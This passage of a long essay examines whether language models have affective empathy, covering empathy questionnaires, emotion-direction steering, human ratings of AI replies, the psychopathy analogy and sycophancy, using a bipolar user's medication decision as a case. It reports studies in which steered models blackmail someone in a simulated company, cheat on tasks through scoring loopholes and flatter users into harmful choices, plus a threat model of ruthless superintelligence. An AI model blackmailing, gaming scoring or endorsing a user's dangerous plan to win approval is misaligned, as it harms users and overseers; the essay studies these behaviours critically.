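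Psychology students had averaged about 44.5 in an earlier study. GPT-4o scored 14, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 12.5 and Gemini 1.5 Pro 12. Five of the 11 models scored 0. Williams and Rosman conclude that the models have far less affective empathy than humans, and they attribute the gap to a lack of genuine emotional experience.

These totals are suspiciously low. The next table shows what different ways of answering would produce.

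| How the model answers | Total with cold items reversed | Total without reversal |
|---|---|---|
| "Always" to warm items, "never" to cold ones | 64 | 32 |
| "Sometimes" to everything | 32 | 32 |
| "Never" to everything | 32 | 0 |
| "Never" to warm items, "always" to cold ones | 0 | 32 |
| Refuses every item, and each refusal counts as 0 | 0 | 0 |

A model that denied having any feelings, warm or cold, should score 32, and a model that answered at random should average 32. To score 0 under the correct rules, a model would have to claim that other people's tears always irritate it and that it never feels concern for anyone. It is hard to believe that five models did this, especially since two of them, TinyLlama and Phi-2, scored close to chance on the test of emotional understanding.

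A more likely explanation is that the researchers counted refusals as 0 or did not reverse-score the cold items. In the main text, they describe the total only as the sum of the responses, and they put the detailed scoring criteria in a supplement. If either explanation is right, the gap between models and students is partly an artefact of the scoring.

Even if such items were scored correctly, it would be unclear what a model's answers mean. A student who says that she often has tender feelings for less fortunate people is relying on memories, perhaps of passing a homeless man on her way to class. She may exaggerate, but her answer has some connection to what she has felt. A model at the start of a new chat has no such memories. Its answer could be a prediction of what people usually write, or a phrase that its developer rewarded during training. The answer would be a self-report only if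 it depended on the state it describes.

In 2025, Jack Lindsey at Anthropic artificially activated the representation of a concept inside the company's Claude models and asked whether they noticed an unusual thought. Claude Opus 4.1 noticed and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time. This suggests that a model's reports about itself can carry some information about its internal states, but they are far too unreliable for researchers to take its questionnaire answers on trust.

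The wording of the prompt could also change the score. Williams and Rosman asked the models to respond as if they were evaluating their own emotional experiences. This invites a model to pretend, so its score may depend on how readily it does so. The same model could easily score close to 60 if told to answer as a devoted hospice nurse and close to 0 if told to answer as a cold-hearted film villain, with no change to its parameters. People can fake answers too, but a person who fakes warmth still has a usual way of responding to others, which the questionnaire is meant to measure. It is less clear which of a model's possible characters the score should describe.

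Training has a similar effect. If a developer rewards replies such as "As an AI, I don't have feelings", the model will rate the tender-feelings item "never" or decline to rate it. A competitor might train an otherwise similar model to be open-minded about its inner life, and that model could score much higher because the two companies have different policies.

Some direct evidence suggests that such claims are easy to shift. In 2025, Cameron Berg and colleagues found that suppressing internal features associated with deception and role-play made a Llama model more likely to claim subjective experience. We can't tell from the claims alone whether the model had been hiding its experience or the change weakened the effect of its training to deny having any.

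The conclusion about genuine experience therefore doesn't really come from the scores. If GPT-4o had scored 45, few people would have concluded that it feels as much for others as a psychology student does, so a low score should not persuade us that it feels less. Williams and Rosman acknowledge that self-report is a doubtful measure of affective empathy even in people.

### When a suitable reply counts as affective empathy

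Bollepally and colleagues avoid this problem by redefining affective empathy as the capacity to generate a response that is "appropriately aligned with or responsive to" another person's emotional state. This makes affective empathy a behavior, so researchers can look for it in a model's reply without asking whether the model feels anything. Bollepally and colleagues state that their comparison with human empathy is functional and does not imply humanlike feeling.

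The change matters because the usual definition requires the empathiser to feel something. If Daniel's throat tightens when he sees his colleague crying, but he leaves the room without a word, he has affective empathy on the usual definition but not on the new one. A printed condolence card might qualify under the new definition, since its message suits the reader's grief. Bollepally and colleagues describe something closer to supportive behaviour, which in people may come from empathic concern, good manners or professional training. When one paper reports that models have low affective empathy and another finds signs of it, the papers may therefore differ only in how they define the term.

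To measure the response, Bollepally and colleagues first found a direction for each emotion. At layer 11, the model represents a text as a list of 3,072 numbers, or a point in a space with that many dimensions. For "furious", for example, they averaged the points for all the furious descriptions and subtracted the average for all ten emotions. This gives the direction from the average emotional description to the average furious one.

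They then generated 200 replies to opening messages from conversations, 20 for each emotion. For each pair of message and reply, they calculated

drift = cos(message, emotion direction) − cos(reply, emotion direction)

The cosine measures how closely two arrows align, from 1 if they point in the same direction to 0 if they are at right angles. Positive drift means the reply is less like the user's emotion than the user's message was. The table's last column gives the share of replies that resembled the user's emotion more than any of the other nine emotions.

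| User's emotion | Average drift | Replies closest to that emotion |
|---|---|---|
| Grateful | −0.070 | 85% |
| Hopeful | 0.017 | 75% |
| Afraid | 0.140 | 20% |
| Devastated | 0.166 | 0% |
| Furious | 0.269 | 10% |

The replies kept or amplified pleasant emotions and moved away from unpleasant ones, especially anger. Across all ten emotions, 77 per cent of the replies showed positive drift, and the average cosine fell from 0.239 to 0.125.

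Drift measures how closely a reply matches the user's emotion, but the definition of empathy calls for a suitable response, which may express a different emotion. A calm, kind reply to a furious user would show far more drift than an equally furious one, so this result does not show that the model lacks empathy. The model may have been calming people down, or it may have learned to sound positive whatever they say. Bollepally and colleagues recognise both possibilities and say they would need human judges to choose between them.

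The test messages are also a weak point. One of the messages labelled "furious" reads, in full, "I spent 5 hours baking a cake yesterday." The label describes the whole conversation, in which something presumably happened to the cake, but the model received only this sentence, which expresses no anger. The prompt also had the model act as a medical assistant and reply in one or two sentences, which would encourage a calm tone.

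### Finding an emotion direction and changing it

Researchers can also add a direction like the one for fury to the model's internal activity while it is writing, a technique called steering. If the model's behaviour then changes, the representation influences behaviour. Steering supports stronger conclusions than a probe or a brain scan can, because the researchers change the representation themselves.

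The best-known study of this kind is *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), by Nicholas Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic, who studied Claude Sonnet 4.5. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, repeated the part that finds the directions, using Google's Gemma 2 27B. It works as follows:

1. Claude writes 205,200 short stories, 12 for each combination of 171 emotions and 100 topics.
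2. The model under study reads each story, and the researcher records its internal activity, averaged from the 50th token (a word or part of a word) onwards. By then the emotion should be clear.
3. The researcher averages the activity for all the stories about one emotion and subtracts the average for all 171. Because every emotion appears with the same topics, this largely removes the effect of the topic.
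4. The researcher removes patterns that also vary strongly between emotionally neutral dialogues, since these probably have nothing to do with emotion.

If v is the resulting direction and h is the model's activity at some layer, steering replaces h with

h + αv

where α sets the strength. A positive α makes the activity more like that of a story about the emotion, and a negative one makes it less so.

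Sofroniew and colleagues steered Claude in a simulated company where it could blackmail someone. According to the summary in *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026), strengthening the "desperate" direction raised the rate of blackmail from 22 to 72 per cent, and strengthening the "calm" direction reduced it to zero. The directions also affected the model's preferences and its tendency to flatter users and to cheat on tasks by exploiting loopholes in the scoring.

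Other studies suggest that such directions are common. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* found that steering changed behaviour in models with 124 million to 3 billion parameters. *Emotions Where Art Thou* (2025) used a related method to change the emotional tone of text in several languages, with weaker results in Hindi than in German. It describes this as shifting the model's "internal affective state", but angrier or sadder text is not enough by itself to establish that.

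### Emotion or knowledge about emotion?

Sofroniew and colleagues call their finding "functional emotions", meaning patterns of behaviour like those of a person influenced by an emotion. They do not claim that Claude feels anything. A simpler explanation is that the model has learned from fiction and correspondence how desperate people act, and steering makes it write as a desperate character, which a novelist can do without being desperate. Steering would raise the blackmail rate under either explanation, so the finding matters for safety.

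Hollowell's results fit this simpler explanation. Gemma 2 27B is a base model, so it has had no training to act as an assistant and has no settled character that could have feelings. Yet its emotion directions have much the same layout as Claude's. In both models, the most important dimension runs from unpleasant to pleasant emotions and accounts for about 27 per cent of the variation. The emotions' positions on this dimension correlate with people's ratings of how pleasant they are at 0.72 in Gemma and 0.81 in Claude. With only 45 emotions in the comparison, that difference could easily be due to chance.

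Hollowell also found a correlation of 0.48 between people's ratings of pleasantness and the fixed representations that Gemma assigns to words before it processes a sentence. Psychologists have known since the 1950s that pleasantness is a leading dimension of the meaning of ordinary words, so we would expect a system that learns how people use words to learn it. For the second dimension, which runs from calm to excited emotions, the correlation rose from 0.18 in the word representations to 0.67 in the later layers, so the model does more than look up each word's representation. But Hollowell does not count this dimension as replicated, because it appeared only with the full set of emotions and late in the network.

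Hollowell also notes that Claude wrote all the stories, so the study shows only how Gemma represents emotion as Claude portrays it in fiction. At least 52 per cent of the directions responded most strongly to tokens with no emotional meaning of their own. Even in documents that contained the name of the emotion, the response peaked on that word only 6.1 per cent of the time. Hollowell did not steer the model, so the study is not evidence about behaviour.

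It also matters whose emotion a direction represents. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) reports that Claude represents the current speaker's emotion separately from that of the other person in the conversation. The directions for the current speaker's emotion overlap with those from stories about fictional characters. The article concludes that the best current evidence concerns emotion concepts rather than complete artificial emotions.

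This separation suggests a way to test models for something like affective resonance. Representing the user's sadness is user modelling, which belongs with cognitive empathy. The closest counterpart to sharing a feeling would be for the user's sadness to activate the representation of sadness for the model's own turn, and for that second representation to affect the reply in ways that the first could not explain. The drift reported by Bollepally and colleagues does not test this, because their directions do not separate the user's emotion from the speaker's own.

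Goldenberg and Gross, who both study emotion in people, think the term "functional emotions" is too strong for language models, even leaving aside whether the models feel anything (*Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, 2026). They argue that an emotion has two functions. It interprets a situation in light of what matters to the person, and then it reorganises how the person thinks and acts. Fear, for instance, narrows attention and speeds up decisions.

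On the first function, Goldenberg and Gross accept that Claude tracks the emotional significance of a conversation. They object that a single consistent representation of fear looks more like knowledge of a concept than like an emotion, because brain activity during human fear varies between people and occasions. But the method averages the model's activity over 1,200 stories about each emotion, so it would produce a single direction for fear even if that activity varied widely from story to story. The consistency therefore comes partly from the averaging and is weak evidence for either side.

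Their second, more important objection is that Claude's representations change what it writes without narrowing its attention, speeding up its decisions or producing a lasting shift in motivation. The computation for each token does have a fixed structure, as they note, but Bollepally and colleagues found that a model's attention varies with what it reads, so researchers could test whether a "fear" state narrows it. They could strengthen the "afraid" direction and see whether the model gives more weight to threats elsewhere in a long document, and whether the effect lasts after the steering stops. Goldenberg and Gross would accept such evidence, because they do not require a body or conscious experience. They point out that a frightened crowd can behave as if it had a collective emotion without having a single body.

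The smallest model that researchers have managed to steer has 124 million parameters, and hardly anyone would say that it has emotions. If influence on behaviour were enough for an emotion, that model would have emotions too. Those who think that Claude has emotions in some richer sense need to identify something that Claude has and the small model lacks.

### How people rate the replies

People who receive a model's replies usually see only the words, not its test scores or internal activity, and they often find the words compassionate. In 2023, John Ayers and colleagues took 195 medical questions that physicians had answered on a public internet forum and had ChatGPT answer them too. Health professionals who did not know the source of each answer rated 45 per cent of the chatbot's answers as empathetic or very empathetic, compared with 5 per cent of the physicians'. The chatbot's answers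 were also about four times as long. Williams and Rosman caution that the result does not mean that physicians are less empathetic, because physicians often have too much else to do.

In 2025, Dariya Ovsyannikova and colleagues made a more demanding comparison in four experiments with 556 participants in total. Participants read about someone's good or bad experience and rated replies to it. They rated GPT-4's replies as more compassionate than those of both trained crisis responders and volunteers chosen for the quality of their writing, even when they knew which replies came from the model. But the participants were rating replies to other people's experiences, not their own.

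Labeling a reply as AI-written has a clearer negative effect in studies where participants receive the replies themselves. In 2024, Yidan Yin and colleagues had people describe a difficult situation and receive a reply. Replies from a chatbot made them feel more heard than replies from other people, but they felt less heard when a reply was labeled as coming from AI, whoever had written it. In 2025, Matan Rubin and colleagues reported nine studies with 6,282 participants, all of whom received AI-written replies. Those who believed that a human had written the reply found it more empathic and supportive.

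These findings are compatible because the experiments compare different things. Suppose that without labels people would rate a model's reply 5.0 for compassion and a human's 4.5, and that an AI label lowers the rating by 0.3 points. With honest labels, the model's reply still scores higher (4.7 to 4.5), as Ovsyannikova and colleagues found. But the same reply would score 5.0 if people thought a human had written it, so the label also matters, as Yin's and Rubin's groups found.

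Rubin and colleagues found that the penalty for the AI label, with the wording unchanged, came mainly from replies that emphasised sharing the person's feelings and caring about them. It was smaller for replies that mostly showed understanding. People seem more willing to believe that a machine understands them (cognitive empathy) than that it feels for them (affective empathy).

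## Whether language models resemble psychopathy

A machine that understands people but feels nothing for them sounds a lot like Ruth, and several researchers have compared such machines to psychopaths. (Some write "sociopath", which in this debate means much the same thing.) The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Language models understand people well.
2. They do not share anyone's feelings.
3. In humans, understanding without shared feeling goes with callous conduct.
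4. Language models are therefore at risk of callous conduct too.

The last step assumes that this combination would have the same effect in a machine as in a person, even though its causes are very different.

### Who makes the argument

Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues (2023), in *Preventing antisocial robots*, argue that engineers have focused on making machines recognise emotions and perform suitable responses. They believe that leaving out affect promotes sociopathic behaviour, and that the remedy is to make machines themselves vulnerable. In *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?* (Crable, 2026), one of these authors, the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, says that an empathic AI must behave "as if harm and benefit to others are occurring to itself". He proposes giving machines internal variables that represent their health, which good actions would keep in balance and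 harmful ones would upset.

Michael Graziano, a neuroscientist at Princeton, thinks machines resemble sociopaths because they lack consciousness. In an essay quoted by Futurism, he says that consciousness helped make humans empathetic and that we would be sociopaths without it. According to the episode summary in PRISM's *Michael Graziano*, he thinks we are now building sociopathic machines and should give them better models of themselves and of other minds. Christov-Moore and colleagues would presumably object that a better model of other minds only adds to the understanding machines already have.

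Nerantzi (2025), in *"All AIs are Psychopaths"?*, defends a narrower comparison between people with psychopathic traits who are strategic rather than impulsive and AI systems that choose effective means to the goals people give them. She argues that both lack moral emotions such as guilt and compassion. She quotes Jack Abbott, a convict diagnosed with psychopathy, who wrote that he knew some emotions only through words, reading and imagination. A language model learns about emotions in a similar way. But Nerantzi stresses that Abbott could in principle have felt these emotions, while a system that is not sentient could not.

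The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes also predicts sociopathic machines, but his prediction is about artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than humans, rather than today's language models. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), he argues that an AI can do impressive things either by imitating skilled humans or by searching for whatever actions achieve a goal. He thinks language models get their abilities almost entirely from imitation, and the people they imitate are mostly not ruthless. ASI would have to rely on search. Such a system might try to make people happy by forcibly drugging them.

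Evolved social instincts keep humans from being this ruthless, and Byrnes thinks nobody yet knows how to build an equivalent. In *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, he traces our sense that kindness is natural to what he calls Approval Reward, roughly an innate drive to be liked and admired. His argument does not depend on the premise that machines share no feelings, because a search is ruthless if its goal leaves out other people's interests, whatever the system feels.

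### Do models have the psychopathic profile?

Language models often fail to use what they can infer about people unless asked to. This weakens the claim that they understand people, but it makes them more like the offenders in Drayton and colleagues' study.

The claim that models share no feelings is harder to assess. Graziano thinks that language models almost certainly lack genuine emotions because they have no autonomic nervous system, which controls heart rate and sweating. This follows only if emotion requires a body, as William James held when he argued that we are sad because we cry. Goldenberg and Gross reject that requirement. In *AI and Consciousness*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel warns that we could err seriously in either direction, by denying rights to beings who deserve them or by sacrificing human interests for systems that experience nothing.

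Questionnaires have given conflicting results and do not settle whether language models resemble psychopathy. Williams and Rosman reported very low affective empathy in models. Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, gave seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a different questionnaire with scores from 1 to 5. The unmodified models averaged 4.53 on sympathy and compassion but only 3.62 on understanding others' emotions. They also scored lower on psychopathy than on narcissism or Machiavellianism. These answers are the reverse of the psychopathic profile, probably because developers have trained the models to describe themselves as kind and to be modest about their abilities.

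### Would the profile make them callous?

Even in humans, low empathy is only weakly related to aggression, and Almailabi found no sign that understanding others makes callous young offenders commit more crime. Lulla and colleagues' survey of 277 adults suggests that a lack of feeling may not be the main problem. Taking pleasure in other people's suffering was more strongly associated with psychopathic traits (standardised coefficient 0.31) than low sympathy was (0.13). A system that feels nothing cannot enjoy anyone's pain, so we can learn little about it from studying people who do.

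Psychopathy also involves more than a lack of shared feeling. A man who cheats his friends wants their money, and his callousness removes a reason not to take it. Self-interest, a wish to dominate, low fear and impulsivity all give psychopathic people motives for harm or weaken their restraint. A model need not have any of these. If a clinician gave a model the maximum score on all eight PCL-R items about personality, from glibness to lack of remorse, those items would add up to 16 points out of 40, far below the usual cut-off of 30. Several of the remaining items, such as juvenile delinquency and short marriages, could not apply to a model.

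This is not very reassuring, because the strategic people Nerantzi has in mind might not reach the cut-off either, and a developer can give a model a goal that affects its behavior as self-interest would. The comparison also assumes that psychopathy is a sound concept, and *Time to Turn Psychopathy Over to AI?* (Cooperman, 2026) discusses Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen's argument that there are no psychopaths.

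The causes of good behaviour also differ. On Blair's account, a boy learns not to hit his sister because he finds her crying unpleasant. A language model learns from human text, and then from feedback on its replies, without hitting anyone or seeing anyone cry. A weak response to distress therefore cannot have disrupted its moral development in the way Blair describes. The model's tendency to avoid harm depends on its training, so further training may be able to remove it.

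Lulla and colleagues tested how easily this can happen. They trained models to give the most antisocial answer to each item in questionnaires that measure dark personality traits. The smallest set had only 36 items. They then tested the models with other questionnaires, moral dilemmas and choices about lying. The next table gives the averages for models trained on the psychopathy questionnaire and the averages expected from random answers.

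| Measure | Unmodified models | After psychopathy training | Random answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts harm that serves no greater good | 22% | 50% | 50% |
| Accepts harm for a greater good | 50% | 71% | 50% |
| Lies for its own gain (out of 3) | 1.03 | 1.53 | 1.5 |
| Tells a truth that helps someone else (out of 3) | 2.41 | 2.02 | 1.5 |
| Understanding others' emotions (1 to 5) | 3.62 | 3.84 | 3 |
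| Not enjoying others' suffering (1 to 5) | 4.64 | 2.89 | 3 |

Lulla and colleagues conclude that models contain latent antisocial personas that a little training can activate. The understanding score barely changed while the others worsened, a pattern that resembles psychopathy. But four of the six scores moved towards what random answers would produce, and the researchers acknowledge that the training left the models with limited ability to follow instructions. Some of the apparent callousness may therefore be confusion.

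Confusion cannot explain why the models' acceptance of harm for a greater good rose from 50 to 71 per cent. Training on the opposite answers also lowered the models' scores for dark traits, so the content of the answers mattered. A useful control would be to train models on a neutral questionnaire, such as one about food preferences, and see whether they also start accepting pointless harm.

### What makes a simulated agent help

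In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) used a simulation to test whether knowing about another's need is enough to produce help. One agent, the Possessor, has food, and its Partner does not. Each agent's energy is either high or low, and high energy has a 10 per cent chance of dropping to low at each step. The Possessor can eat, which restores its own energy, or pass the food, which restores its Partner's.

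The Possessor learns to reduce its "drive", a number that measures need. The drive is about 0.05 when its energy is high and 3.00 when it is low. In one condition it could see its Partner's energy level, which the researchers call cognitive empathy. In another, which they call affective empathy, its Partner's need formed part of its own drive:

D = D(Possessor) + 0.5 × D(Partner)

If the Possessor is full and its Partner is hungry, D is 0.05 + 0.5 × 3.00 = 1.55. Passing the food reduces it to about 0.08. If both are hungry, eating the food reduces D twice as much as passing it, so the Possessor has reason to feed itself first.

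Possessors with the combined drive shared their food, and those that could only see their Partner's energy level did not. This result was almost certain in advance, because passing food could not reduce a drive that did not include the Partner. It still illustrates that information about someone's need does not by itself provide a reason to help. Possessors that had the combined drive but could not see the Partner's level often passed food whether or not the Partner needed it. Those that had the drive and could see the level passed food mainly when the Partner was hungry.

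Yoshida and Man describe the combined drive as affective empathy, but the equation fits empathic concern just as well. The equation gives the Possessor a stake in its Partner's welfare, and nothing in the simulation shows that the Possessor feels anything. The experiment therefore supports the view that helping requires a motive, without showing that the motive must be a feeling.

It also shows a risk in Damasio's proposal. Agents that looked after only their own energy kept the food they had. A machine that protects its own health has some self-interest, which current models may lack, so whether it behaves well depends on how strongly others' welfare affects it.

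In a more realistic version, the Possessor had to infer its Partner's energy level from an outward expression. It learned to do this from how its own expression varied with its own energy. Its drive then fell whenever its Partner looked well fed. In this simulation, only food could change the Partner's expression. If the Possessor could have made its Partner look content in some other way, it would have had an incentive to do that instead, much as a chatbot may learn to please people without helping them.

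### Other ways to classify models

Alternatively, the comparison with psychopathy and autism may not apply to language models at all. Low affective empathy in a person means that a capacity most people have is weak. If a model has no feelings, it lacks that capacity entirely, so "low" is the wrong description. This is a good reason not to diagnose models, but it doesn't make them safe, since a system with no feelings can still give terrible advice.

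Another view is that models' internal representations of emotion serve some of the functions of affect. The steering experiments on Claude showed that these representations influence its behavior, as emotions do in people. If a representation of a user's distress made harmful replies less likely, it would serve the function that Blair attributes to the distress response, whether or not the model felt anything. But a salesman can also use a customer's distress to close a sale, so researchers would have to test whether the representation makes harmful replies more or less likely.

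A third view is that training can give a model a stable disposition to act with concern without feeling it, so that the model would reliably act as Mina would. A commenter on *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* thinks there is a more than 50 per cent chance that training can give models a good character that survives their later learning.

The reply in the same discussion is that an AI which keeps inventing new fields of knowledge would need some objective to decide which ideas to keep. The more it learned from that objective, the more it would dilute the niceness it got from human text. This is a serious worry about systems that learn on their own for very long periods, but it has little bearing on a chatbot that people use for an evening. Lulla and colleagues' results are more relevant to chatbots because they suggest that a small amount of bad training can undo a good character.

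The last view is that caring requires affect. Carlos Montemayor, Jodi Halpern and Abrol Fairweather argued in 2022 that replacing human empathy in healthcare with AI faces obstacles in principle. They think good clinical empathy requires emotional engagement with the patient as well as an accurate reading of what he feels. A doctor who is worried about a patient notices the hesitation in his voice and asks another question. On this view, caring about someone means that what happens to them matters to you, and nothing matters to a machine that cannot feel.

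Anat Perry made a related point in 2023 about what empathy means to the person who receives it. A friend who sits up with you all night has chosen to spend limited time and energy on you, whereas a chatbot gives up nothing and would do the same for anyone. This explains why people value a reply less when they learn that an AI wrote it. But Perry's point is about how much the gesture means, and a warning that required no sacrifice can still keep somebody from taking a dangerous drug, just as a nurse at the end of a double shift may feel nothing for her tenth patient and still check his dose twice.

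### A user who wants agreement

Bollepally and colleagues note that people now use language models for mental health support and peer counselling, so the difference between comfort and concern has practical consequences. Suppose Nadia, who has bipolar disorder, writes to a chatbot at midnight. She has slept three hours a night all week. She says that lithium has made her feel like a stranger to herself and that she will stop taking it tonight. Everyone else has lectured her, and she asks the chatbot just to say that it supports her.

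A system that understood Nadia would recognise that she feels lonely and that agreement would comfort her. It might also infer that a week of so little sleep could be the start of a manic episode, and that stopping lithium suddenly makes a relapse more likely. But this understanding would not determine whether the system warned her or sold her a herbal remedy.

Sharing Nadia's feelings might make matters worse. She is relieved at the thought of stopping, so a system that felt the same would be relieved too. If it felt her misery instead, agreeing with her would be the quickest way to end the misery for both of them, just as leaving the room is for Daniel.

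Concern for Nadia is about how her life goes after the conversation. A system that acted out of concern would take seriously how awful it is to feel like a stranger to oneself. It would then tell her plainly that it disagrees with stopping her medication tonight, explain why, and urge her to speak to her doctor or an out-of-hours service about her sleep and her dose. It would do this even if she became angry and rated the reply badly.

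### Flattery as a test of concern

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or good advice. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found this tendency in five AI assistants. They also examined the human judgments that developers use in training, in which people choose the better of two replies. People were more likely to prefer a reply that matched their views, and they sometimes preferred a well-written flattering reply to a correct one. A model trained on such choices learns to produce replies that people approve of, which are usually but not always helpful.

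In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model too eager to please. The company said a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed.

Later in 2025, Lujain Ibrahim, Franziska Sofia Hafner and Luc Rocher trained five models to write more warmly and empathetically. The warmer models' error rates were 10 to 30 percentage points higher, and they were more likely to confirm users' false beliefs, especially when the user expressed sadness. This would do the most harm to someone in Nadia's position. These experiments show that a model can have a warm manner without concern for the user, and that training for one can damage the other.

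Users may not notice when a model's replies fail to serve their interests. In a 2025 study of 11 models, Myra Cheng and colleagues found the models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did, including when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. The researchers then had people discuss personal conflicts, some with a flattering model. Those who were flattered became more convinced they were right and less willing to make peace, but they rated the model's replies as better and trusted it more. The high compassion ratings people give AI-written replies are therefore weak evidence that the replies serve the recipient's interests.

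All of these models are at least a year old, and newer ones may flatter less. But sycophancy fits the psychopathy analogy poorly in any case, and is more like the failing of a friend who cannot bear to disappoint anyone. A con man flatters people to get something from them, whereas a sycophantic model does it because people rewarded similar replies, and it gains nothing obvious from Nadia's trust.

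This also complicates Byrnes's suggestion that a drive for approval helps to make humans kind. Training language models to win approval has made them flattering as well as helpful. One difference may be that a person usually faces the consequences of their advice. If Mina told Nadia to stop taking her lithium, Mina might be visiting her in hospital a month later, and their friends would know what Mina had said. When a model is trained on Nadia's thumbs-up, the rating reflects only how she felt when she read the reply.

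### What would tell the positions apart

The simplest experiment would vary Nadia's distress and the harmfulness of her plan separately. A model that acts out of concern should agree with harmless plans and resist harmful ones, however upset she is. If a model endorsed the lithium plan 10 per cent of the time when she was calm and 60 per cent when she was desperate, her distress would be making it more likely to agree, when it should be making it more careful.

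Researchers could base a second test on Batson's escape experiment. They could tell the model that Nadia will not rate the conversation, or let it end the chat without replying. If it still warned her, a habit of seeking approval would be a less likely explanation for the warning. The result would be hard to interpret if the model could detect that it was being tested, because developers may have rewarded good behaviour in tests.

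Researchers could test whether emotion representations function as affect does by suppressing a model's representation of the user's distress and counting its harmful replies. An increase would suggest that the representation restrains harm, as Blair thinks distress does in children. They would also need to check that the model could still identify the user's feelings, since an increase might otherwise reflect only impaired understanding. If suppression changed neither the model's understanding nor its behaviour, its good conduct would not depend on that representation, which would favour the view that concern can be a trained disposition.

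Researchers could test the psychopathy analogy against Byrnes's argument by giving several models a sales target and having them talk to a lonely customer. If the analogy is right, models that understand people better should exploit the customer's loneliness more. If Byrnes is right, exploitation should instead increase with how much of a model's ability comes from training to achieve goals, even among models that understand people equally well.

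Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather claim that genuine care requires feeling, and none of these experiments could refute that claim. Even if a model warned Nadia every time, under every condition, they could accept the result and still deny that the model cared about her.
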